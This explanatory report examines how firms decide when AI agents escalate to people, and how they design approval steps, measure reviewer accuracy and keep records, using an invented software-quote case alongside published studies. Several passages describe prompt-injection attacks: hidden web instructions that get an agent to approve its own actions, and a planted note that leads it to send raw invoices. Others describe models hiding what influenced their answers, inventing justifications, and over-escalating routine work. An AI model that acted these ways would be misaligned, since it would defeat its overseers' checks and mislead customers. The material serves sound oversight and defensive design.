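*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that if a person who takes over always gets the answer right, the agent should ideally escalate when its own chance of being right is below 1 − *c* / *L*. If the reviewer catches only a share *d* of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *c* / (*d* × *L*), which is 99.3% for the quote. The agent would have to tell a quote that is 99% likely to be right from one that is 99.5% likely, and few people could do that either.

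They then tested eight models on predicting recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or a guest had cancelled a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In some runs the prompt included a hint and stated how often that hint was right, so the researchers could measure how much accuracy each model required before acting. GPT-5-mini acted on most predictions once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%. For two other models the fitted threshold was over 100%, meaning that they would probably escalate most cases even if their predictions were certain to be right.

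The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. In 66% of 304 comparisons, the estimate was too high. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% against an actual 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on spotting toxic comments. A firm that checked only the average would have missed these errors and given the model the wrong tasks.

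These models are small or no longer current, and newer ones may assess themselves more accurately. But models in the same family differed, so a firm that moves to a larger one may find that its agent escalates far more or far less often than before.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one small model to calculate the expected cost of acting from the accuracy given in the hint, and it then made the right choice almost every time. When they removed the hint, the model made up accuracy figures, and its score fell to about 84%. A model can evidently learn to apply a threshold without learning how often it is wrong, so the firm has to supply the error rate from its own records.

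A company can use uncertainty scores without treating them as probabilities. *LEASH* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer and hand difficult tasks to a stronger agent. The paper sets the handoff threshold so that a chosen share of tasks crosses it, so the scores only need to put tasks in roughly the right order. If the software firm's staff can review 20 quotes out of 100, the same method would send them the 20 with the highest uncertainty. This controls the workload, but the firm still wouldn't know how many errors are in the other 80.

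The threshold also has to apply to whole tasks. *LEASH* uses each task's highest score, because one uncertain step is enough to trigger the handover. If a firm instead flagged the most uncertain 5% of steps, and each quote took 25 steps, about 72% of quotes would contain at least one flagged step, assuming the flags fell at random.

### Asking whether help would help

If an agent escalates only the decisions it is unsure about, it can send reviewers questions they can't answer and let through mistakes they could easily correct. The software firm's agent might ask a salesperson whether the customer expects attachments in the export, when the salesperson could only guess. It might also be confident in the two-week date and go ahead without asking an engineer, who could correct it in ten seconds.

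In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold on the chance that support, which can come from a person, a database or another tool, would materially improve the agent's output. They prove that this threshold minimizes requests for support while limiting how often the agent acts alone when support would have helped. In the cost formula, this chance is roughly *p* × *d*, the chance that the agent is wrong and the reviewer fixes it. For the quote it is 1.8%, well above the 0.42% (*c* / *L*) at which a review pays for itself.

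The firm can't observe this chance directly, because it learns whether a review would have helped only by doing one. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm therefore requests support in a small, random share of the cases it would otherwise let through. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, the algorithm requested support much less often than the model did when deciding for itself. It also missed no more, and sometimes fewer, of the cases where support would have helped. The software firm could make similar random checks without an algorithm by having a salesperson read a few randomly chosen quotes that its rule sends automatically.

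Lago, which makes billing software, ignores model confidence when deciding how much autonomy to allow. According to Sarkissian (2026), in *Removing humans from the loop has become a status symbol*, the company sets autonomy for each task rather than each agent, based on the task's ambiguity, impact and reversibility. An agent therefore gets more freedom to fix a typo than to change how the software handles tax. Before changing any code, the agent must name an existing, tested piece of code to follow. If it finds none, or finds two that conflict, it stops.

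Lago adopted the rule about conflicts after an agent found two live versions of the same calculation that gave different results and made the mistake of confidently declaring one of them obsolete. In another case, a customer's fixed charge no longer matched the add-on it came from. Nobody had decided what should happen when the two diverged, so the agent reported the problem and left the code alone, even though the fix looked obvious.

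Lago's agents write code, and a developer still reviews every change, so the company's experience doesn't show that the rule would work for quotes. The $12,000 quote was itself a precedent, so an agent told to follow precedents could have copied it. To prevent that, the firm would have to count only the current price list as tested and treat any disagreement with an old quote as a reason to stop. It should also have a program make the comparison, because the models in Liu and colleagues' tests often carried on when two pieces of evidence disagreed.

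### How often to check a long job

A company that decides a person should review the quote must also decide when. If the agent takes 24 steps to prepare the quote and gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance that all 24 are right is about 62%. A salesperson who looks only at the finished email may have to send the whole job back, but checking every step would be about as much work as writing the quote.

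Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of human checks as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people supervise agents. Most looked at the result, went back to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Each step takes time, and an unnoticed early mistake lengthens both the search and the rework.

The model calculates the expected time for every pair of checkpoints. If all the steps between two checks go right, the user spends only a moment confirming the result. Otherwise, the user inspects the steps one by one from the last check, and the agent repeats everything from the first mistake onwards. A program then works backwards from the end of the job to find the schedule that takes the least time. In one example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each check, inspection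 or repeated step takes one unit of time. A user who has confirmed the first step should then check after the second, third and fifth steps.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Participants finished 13.54% faster with intermediate checks than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks.

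The model measures every mistake by the time it wastes and assumes the agent can redo the work. This assumption holds while the agent is preparing the quote. Checking early which price list it has opened takes seconds and could save a lot of rework. The assumption fails once the agent sends the email, but the model always puts a check after the last step, which for a quote should be just before sending.

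It also assumes that people can recognize a mistake when they check. In the earlier study, some participants missed an error in a hotel booking because the hotel the agent picked cost slightly more but had better transport links. A two-week delivery date could easily look just as reasonable to a salesperson who hasn't spoken to the engineers.

### Whether a review has to change the outcome

Some consultants think that companies review far too much. In *The agentic enterprise*, Chen argues that a checkpoint is justified only if the reviewer changes the outcome. He describes salespeople approving the notes that an agent writes in the customer database after a call. He reports that they approve more than 95% of such work in every sales organisation his firm has worked with. He advises removing any checkpoint with an approval rate that high, or replacing it with spot checks, unless a mistake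 would be expensive.

Chen sells advice on adopting agents, and his figures come from his own clients, but he is probably right about the call notes, because a salesperson who spots a mistake later can usually fix it in a couple of minutes. But the 95% test fails badly for quotes. In the invented case, the reviewer approves 98.2% of quotes and changes only 1.8%, yet each review costs $25 and saves $108 on average. The exception for expensive mistakes matters much more than the approval rate, and Chen himself would keep a person for customer messages that carry legal risk.

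A high approval rate can also mean either that the agent is accurate or that the reviewer is missing its errors. A reviewer approves 98% of quotes if the agent gets 2% wrong and the reviewer catches them all, but also if the agent gets 20% wrong and the reviewer catches only a tenth of them. In the second case, 18 wrong quotes in every 100 reach customers. Chen would take the high approval rate as a reason to remove the checkpoint, while IMDA warns that a low rate of changes may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The firm can't tell whether the agent is accurate without rechecking some of the approved quotes.

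Other companies keep certain decisions with people regardless of how often those people change the outcome. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers because hiring has a large effect on people's lives. That reason applies even if recruiters are no more accurate than the agent. A rejected candidate, or a customer who thinks a quote is unfair, can ask a person to explain the decision, and that person may have the authority to change it.

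The cost formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the errors a reviewer catches. The benefit disappears, though, if the reviewer has no real chance to refuse. A salesperson who approves 200 quotes a day can spend a couple of minutes at most on each. If a quote is wrong, the firm can blame the salesperson, but that doesn't help it prevent the next mistake.

Accountability doesn't always require a person to approve each action. At One NZ, every deployed agent has a named business owner, who monitors its performance and answers for its results. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, and presumably did not check every entry. The software firm's head of pricing could answer for the $18,000 list price in the same way. A delivery date that depends on which engineer is free this month is harder to settle in advance, so a person has to check it before the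 agent promises it.

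## How an approval step works and how often reviewers catch errors

An approval step holds a proposed action until a named person accepts, changes or rejects it, so an engineer can check the two-week date before the email is sent. The step does little good if the agent can send the email without approval or if the reviewer rarely notices mistakes.

### The $12,000 quote in an approval step

A well-designed approval step could handle the invented quote as follows:

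1. The agent proposes a complete action. It submits the customer's address and the full text of the email, so nobody has to approve a vague request to "send a quote".
2. The system saves a fixed copy of the proposal and of the facts behind it: the customer's request, the old quote that the agent found and the current price list.
3. A named salesperson opens the proposal. Her screen shows the $12,000, the rule that prices must come from the current list, the list price of $18,000, and the four weeks that the firm promised in its recent export quotes. She corrects the price, asks an engineer about the date and changes that too.
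4. She approves the corrected email. Her approval covers only that text and expires at the end of the day.
5. A separate program, which alone has the password to the firm's outgoing mailbox, checks that the approval matches the text and is still valid. It sends the email once and marks the approval as used.

The approval expires because the facts behind it can change. If the email sat in a queue for a week, another customer might have taken the engineer's time, or the firm might have raised its prices.

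### Why the agent should propose the email but not send it

Before companies used agents, the person who approved a change to a program typically made it under their own login, so the change couldn't go ahead without them. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may now hold the login while the person reviews the change somewhere else. A bug, or an instruction hidden in a customer's email, could then lead the agent to act before anyone has reviewed the change. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't prevent this or show which version Alice saw.

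The version matters because the agent may still be able to change the text. Suppose the salesperson approves the $18,000 email, and the agent then regenerates the whole message to fix a spelling mistake. The new text might give a different date, or bring back the $12,000 from the old quote. The firm's records would show that the salesperson approved the quote, and she could get the blame for a price she had taken out.

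*Guarded Commits* proposes a design that closes both gaps. It stores a hash of the approved text, a short code that a program calculates from the text and that changes if anybody alters even one character. If the approver edits the draft, the system stores hashes of the original, the edit and the result. The program that holds the login acts only if four conditions hold:

- The steps that the job actually went through included the required approval.
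- The approver decided under the version of the company's rules, and with the stored records, that the system fixed when the job began.
- The text matches the approved version exactly.
- If the approval reuses an earlier decision or comes from an automatic rule, the reuse or rule is valid for this case.

If the connection fails partway through, the program tries again with the same reference code so the receiving system can recognise the repeat. An ordinary email system may not check the code, so a customer could get the same quote twice, but they would mind that much less than a second charge to their card.

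Nobody has yet compared the design with a working company's approval process. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the check behind the first condition on 999 artificial workflows, some of which had a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval or one that covered only some routes to the action. The check classified all 999 correctly. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves, so this mainly shows that the program does what they intended.

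They also replayed 271,035 records of people's past decisions on code changes, translations and writing suggestions, to see how many reviews a company could skip. For translations, reusing earlier decisions on identical passages would have avoided 16.8% of reviews. Adding an automatic rule for short, low-risk passages that passed basic checks raised this to 25%, but doubled the share of all cases where the outcome differed from the human decision, from 5.3% to 10.6%. People had originally changed roughly 63% of the extra passages the rule let through.

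Many of those changes may have been matters of taste, such as smoother phrasing. But the rule sounded safe, and a software firm could easily write a similar one for "short, standard quotes". Before adopting it, the firm should check how often its salespeople have changed such quotes.

### Magentic-UI's action guard

*Guarded Commits* leaves the company to decide which actions need approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that decides this while an agent uses a web browser. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so a person must approve it. The agent can scroll down a page without approval because scrolling is never irreversible. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a separate language model judges whether to ask the user.

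An agent that sends a quote through a webmail page clicks a button to do it, so under these labels a language model would decide whether anyone reviewed the $12,000 email. That is a weak safeguard. In Project Vend, an AI supervisor shared many of the blind spots of the agent it supervised. The software firm could give its agent a separate tool for submitting quotes and label it "always".

Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, including a fake browser update and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None worked with the normal protections on. With the protections off, hidden instructions could get the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. A company therefore has to keep both the mailbox password and the approve button out of the agent's reach.

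Twelve people also tried the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once. Several wanted to approve payments and one mentioned emails, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. A salesperson who only needs to correct a price would want one too. Some commercial products already offer this. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can either ask a person to confirm an action or hand back control so the person can change it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

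The workflow controls in *Guarded Commits* and Magentic-UI can ensure that a person makes the decision and that the agent can't bypass it, but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, they can't ensure that the person decides correctly. In the Magentic-UI study, one participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium ticket prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

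### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of looking for independent evidence. It can affect even the first quote a salesperson reads in the morning, whereas approval fatigue builds up over the day, as people who have approved many harmless requests start approving new ones out of habit. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

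Checking less is often reasonable. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry. One said they examined the system's work at first, then left it alone once it seemed to be doing well. Some chose to check less, but others noticed they had been doing so only when something had gone wrong.

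Badly designed requests make fatigue worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt left out information users needed. For example, it might show the command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. Similarly, a salesperson who sees only "Send quote to customer?" lacks the information needed to review the quote.

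### Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages

Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients do a job much like the salesperson's. In a 2025 simulation study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors fixed them before sending the replies.

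The 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

If the firm's salesperson also caught only a third of errors, a $25 review would save 0.03 × ⅓ × $6,000, or $60 per quote. The review would still pay for itself, but two-thirds of wrong quotes would reach customers.

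The comparison is rough. No real patient depended on the doctors' answers, so they may have taken less care than usual. Some business errors are also easier to catch, because anyone can compare a price with a list, while spotting bad medical advice takes medical knowledge. The two-week date is more like the medical case, since the email looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the engineers are doing. More than a fifth of the doctors' drafts were wrong, compared with 3% of the firm's quotes, so if people check less after a long run of good drafts, the salesperson could do worse than the doctors did.

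Some medical evidence is more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors deleted the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are probably easier to catch, because a doctor who was in the room knows what people said.

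Reviewers find it harder to notice what is missing. The audit of emergency department drafts also found six omissions, but when the six doctors wrote the same notes without AI, they left out the same items 58% of the time. A salesperson who wouldn't have thought to exclude attachments from the data export probably won't notice that the agent didn't exclude them.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and finds that clinicians in pilots in real clinics seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them first. This suggests that they read the drafts, but a clinician can rewrite a clumsy sentence and still miss a wrong dose in the next one. The pilots also didn't consistently save time, which weakens the case for having an agent draft and a person check.

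### People who approve agents' actions

An agent's request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the recipient and the tool, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The mistake in the $12,000 quote also happened earlier, when the agent searched old quotes, and the final email shows no trace of it.

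The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
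| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the fullest screens approved far fewer unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by about eight more percentage points, but this could be chance, because the 95% interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Reorganising the facts made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

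The volunteers with more information also turned down more legitimate requests, although that difference could be due to chance. If the same rates applied to 100 of the firm's quotes, three of them wrong, moving from the barest screen to the best one would catch about one more wrong quote and hold up about six more correct ones. Catching the wrong quote would save the firm $6,000, while the six delays would cost about $650 at an average of $108 per overnight delay, so the better screen would easily be worth it.

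In practice the gain may be smaller. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media. They also had good reason to be suspicious, because half of what they saw was unsafe. A salesperson who sees three bad quotes in 100 has much less reason to be suspicious.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people notice when closer checking is necessary by having 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants easily identified the visible failures but often missed the other defects, yet were still confident in their work. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect.

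An outdated price is easy to miss in a well-written email because nothing on the page looks wrong. A salesperson can check the customer's name, the spelling and the arithmetic and feel that she has reviewed the email properly.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code come from ordinary work, not from an experiment in which people know they are being watched. The share of sessions with full auto-approval roughly doubles between a user's first 50 sessions and the 750th. Interruptions also nearly double, to about 9% of turns. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, usually under a minute.

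One interpretation is that people grow careless. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users grant more freedom but don't step in much more often. They interrupt about nine turns in 100, and many of those interruptions may have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they add context or correct the agent in about three turns out of 100.

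Anthropic's explanation, that users are switching from approval to monitoring, fits the figures for its own employees. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If they had stopped paying attention, the success rate would probably not have risen so much, though better models could explain both changes.

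The data can't settle the question because they are averages for users with similar experience, and don't show whether the people who switch on auto-approval are also the ones who interrupt. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise may also come from users who take a while to change the setting. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests, but a high approval rate is as ambiguous here as it is for quotes.

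Even if Anthropic is right, monitoring suits code much better than messages, which the firm can't take back once they are sent. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A salesperson monitoring the quoting agent would have to spot a wrong price in the moment before the agent sent the email. To give her more time, the firm would have to hold the email until she had read it, which would make her review an approval step again.

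### Making reviews catch more errors

The simplest improvement is to ask for fewer reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second can be less safe despite the extra reviews, because a tired reviewer approves dangerous actions along with the rest.

The software firm can work out when this happens. In the earlier example of 100 quotes, the 20 custom quotes contained an average of 2.6 errors in total, and the 80 standard ones contained 0.4. A salesperson who reads only the custom quotes and catches 60% of their errors stops 1.56 errors on average. If she read all 100, she would have to catch at least 52% of the errors to stop as many. If the extra reading lowers her rate to 50%, the firm pays for 80 more reviews and sends out more errors than if she had read only the custom quotes.

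Making silent defects visible also helps. The screen could show above the approve button that the $12,000 comes from an earlier quote and that the current list price is $18,000, with links to both documents. The firm should have an ordinary program produce this comparison from stored records, because an agent that trusted the old quote may well describe it as the current price. Hossain and colleagues built their screen on the same principle and never relied on the agent's account of what it had done.

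Their monitoring program detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test, so a request that triggers no warning may still be unsafe. But when they used the program to block actions automatically, the share of attacks in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 43.3% to 5%, without a person having to notice anything. Where a program can reliably recognise an error, such as a price that doesn't match the list, the firm should block the email automatically and have the salesperson check the date and the wording.

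Reviewers also need enough time, although the evidence for this is weaker. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about twice as long with the fullest screens as with the barest one and made better decisions, but they also had more information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of information. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, a person could review about 106 drafts in eight hours without a break, so a salesperson with 200 quotes to approve that day would have to skim.

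The firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as researchers do. It could take a correct quote, change the price or date, and put it in the queue without telling the salesperson reviewing it. From the share of planted errors she catches, the firm could tell whether a high approval rate comes from an accurate agent or from missed errors, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

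A handful of planted errors is too few to measure how often a reviewer catches errors. If she catches six out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between about 50% and 70%. A team that handles 200 quotes a day could plant 100 errors in a month by adding five a day.

It is uncertain whether planted errors also keep reviewers alert. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that finding an article the AI had invented "snapped me out of it", but the interviews couldn't establish how long such an effect lasts. A salesperson may also resent the tests, especially if her manager uses them to punish her, so the firm should tell its staff that it plants errors, even if it doesn't say which ones. She will sometimes approve a planted quote, so the program that holds the mailbox password must detect and discard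 every one before it can reach a customer.

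## The record needed to defend a decision to a customer

Suppose the salesperson caught both mistakes in the agent's draft, so on 1 June the customer received a quote for $18,000 with delivery in four weeks. The customer accepted, and the firm delivered on time. In September the customer asks for $6,000 back after hearing that another company paid $12,000 for the same feature. The quote was right, but the firm now has to show that to a customer who has a reason to doubt it.

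### What the customer will ask

The customer probably has four questions, and the firm can answer them only if it kept the right facts at the time.

| The customer's question | What the firm needs to have kept | The record of this quote |
|---|---|---|
| What did you tell me? | The exact message it sent, and any later corrections | The email of 1 June, offering the feature for $18,000 in four weeks without attachments; no corrections |
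| On what basis? | The request, the data used and the version of the rule in force that day | The customer's email, the June price list and an engineer's note about her free time |
| Who agreed to it? | The agent's proposal, the approver's name, and any edits with the reasons for them | The agent proposed $12,000 and two weeks; the salesperson changed both and approved the result |
| Did you treat me like other customers? | The same facts for similar sales, and the reason for each exception | This year 14 businesses paid $18,000 and two charities paid $17,100 |

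The firm should keep the agent's rejected draft, even though it contains the price the customer is now asking for. A customer who learned of the draft could argue that $12,000 was fair because the firm's own system had generated it. One sentence from the salesperson on 1 June, such as "agent copied a 2023 quote, price must come from the current list", would answer that argument. Corrections should go in as new entries so that the original stays readable.

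The question about other customers is the hardest to answer because the firm usually can't show one customer another's contract. It can give totals, as in the table, but only if it kept comparable records for the other sales.

### How the dispute ends

With this record, the firm can reply the same afternoon. It can send the June price list and explain that the other company bought in 2023, when the list price was $12,000, and that every business that bought the feature this year paid $18,000. The customer may still feel unlucky, but it has little basis for disputing the price.

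Without the record, the firm has only a sent email and an invoice. The salesperson left in July, and somebody has overwritten the June price list. A manager asks the agent why the price was $18,000, and it replies that the price reflected the complexity of the customer's data. The manager forwards this to the customer, who points out that the other company has far more data. The price was correct, but the firm can't support the reason it gave, so it refunds $3,000 to keep the account.

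The firm would have a harder time explaining the difference if the $12,000 had been one salesperson's private discount. It could still do so if he had written down a reason, such as a three-year contract. Without a written reason, even a perfect record of this customer's own quote wouldn't help much.

### Logs and justifications

A log lists what a system did, while a justification explains why the outcome was right under the company's rules. The log for the agent's original draft might show 24 timestamped tool calls, including one that opened the 2023 quote. To justify the $18,000 price, the company needs only the rule that prices come from the current list, the list price on 1 June and the fact that the customer is a business rather than a charity.

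A complete log can record a wrong decision. If the firm had sent the $12,000 email, the log would show exactly how the agent arrived at that wrong price. A justification alone is also insufficient, because somebody could have written it in September to fit a price chosen in June. The firm needs both the log and the justification, with dates that show the rule existed before the quote.

One way to test a justification is to give a stranger the stored facts and the written rule and see whether they reach the same answer. They would for the price, and the pricing tool can write that justification automatically. The four-week timeline depended on an engineer's judgement, which nobody can recalculate, so the record should name the engineer and show what she knew, such as which other projects she had that month.

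### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

When the manager asked the agent in September, the model had no memory of June, so it could only write a plausible explanation from whatever text it had. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Storing that reasoning would at least preserve text from the time of the decision, but it is often not what researchers call faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what actually influenced the answer.

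*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, then examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Depending on the model, the hint was acknowledged in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. When the hint played on the models' tendency to agree with people, they acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time, which is worrying for an agent that negotiates with customers.

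A customer would normally see only the final answer, where the models disclosed much less. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answer in only 28.6%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer naturally leaves things out. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An old quote would look like a helpful hint to the software firm's agent. The agent might copy the $12,000 and then attribute the price to the amount of work involved.

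The exact rates are uncertain. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and answering a multiple-choice question is not much like preparing a quote. Reasoning from newer models may also include more of what influenced the answer. Other researchers, including Baker and colleagues, argue that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it isn't fully faithful. That seems right for an internal investigation, where a mention of the 2023 quote in the agent's reasoning would give the firm a good lead. But the quote may have influenced the price even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

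A firm can test the agent's stated reason for a price by changing the factor the agent named and running the request again. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, describes this method. If the agent attributes the $18,000 price to complex data, the firm can rerun the request with simpler data. If the price stays the same, complexity probably wasn't the reason. The firm can do this only if it recorded which model and instructions it used in June.

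Similar tests can show whether the agent treats customers alike. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for influences that models don't mention when they decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, and reports statistically significant ones in hiring. The software firm could run 1,000 old requests twice, changing only the customer's country. If 18 quotes rise and 17 fall, the changes look like noise, but chance would rarely produce 30 rises and 5 falls. Reading the agent's explanations one at a time wouldn't reveal such a pattern, because each might sound reasonable.

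### The references Deloitte could not support

In 2025 Deloitte Australia had to defend its work to a client and couldn't support parts of it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm in December 2024 to review the system that checks whether welfare recipients meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

Anyone could check the report's references, except for footnotes that cited interview records "held on file". Emails that DEWR released show that its staff sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems three days before delivery, nine of them about broken links in footnotes. None of the 12 points questioned whether a source existed. In August a journalist passed on an academic's complaint that the report cited works that didn't exist. A table in the released documents marks each reference as accurate or in need of review, with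 notes such as "Unable to find".

Deloitte first proposed telling the press that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources, and assured the department that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Deloitte later also corrected its summary of that case.

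Six of the footnotes had cited the same non-existent book, mostly at different pages. Deloitte replaced all six with one chapter from a real book and gave no page numbers. The chapter may support all six statements, but a source supplied afterwards can't show what the writers relied on. If Deloitte had recorded who opened each source and when, it would probably have discovered that the book didn't exist before the client did.

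On 2 September Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that its use of generative AI to complete citations and summarise a court case had probably contributed to the errors, and that DEWR knew the cause. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but it wrote on 8 September that nobody had told it AI caused the errors. It also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax.

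Deloitte repaid over A$97,000, or about 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The $290,000 in the headline of Paoli (2025), *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, is the price of the whole report in US dollars. In an apology letter that October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department replaced the corrected report with another version in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

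Deloitte stood by its findings throughout, and the findings may have been correct. DEWR asked for a refund without claiming that they were wrong. It had paid for advice backed by clear evidence, and it warned that the bad references put the credibility of the rest of the report at risk. The software firm's customer could react the same way to a correct price with an invented reason.

### What payment records prove

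Payment companies have the most developed systems for recording what an agent had permission to do. An article in Stuff, reprinted from The Conversation, uses an example to show why they need these systems. A person tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show an order from the person's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the instruction.

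Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to make that connection with *mandates*, signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay for. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the customer present works roughly like this:

1. The merchant signs a checkout document that sets out the purchase.
2. The customer sees the purchase on a screen that no language model controls and signs two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. A hash ties both to the merchant's document.
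3. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates with ordinary code and return receipts.

A customer who won't be present for the purchase signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price. The agent then signs the final purchase, and the companies check that it falls within those limits. In a dispute, they recalculate the documents' hashes. If they all match, the documents are evidence of what the customer and each company saw.

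AP2 advertises this as "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", which is an overstatement. A signature shows what the customer approved, and people often approve limits that don't cover everything they care about. A legal article on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all of the customer's limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The mandate would still be valid even though the ticket would be nearly useless.

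The same article describes Visa's rules for agent payments, which *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates to 18 April 2026. Visa requires the company that provides the agent to register and establish a "defensible chain of authorization". The provider must verify the customer's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of the transaction. Following these rules probably protects the provider from fines by the card network, but a customer can still sue over a purchase that went beyond what they allowed.

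Another article on Mondaq calls such purchases "misauthorized" because the customer authorized something and every system worked, but the result isn't what the customer meant. The customer, merchant, payment company and agent platform each hold part of the proof, so the outcome may depend on who kept the best records. A vendor's newsletter, TinyFish, reports that public guides to card disputes don't include a place for the contents of a mandate or the steps behind an agent's decision.

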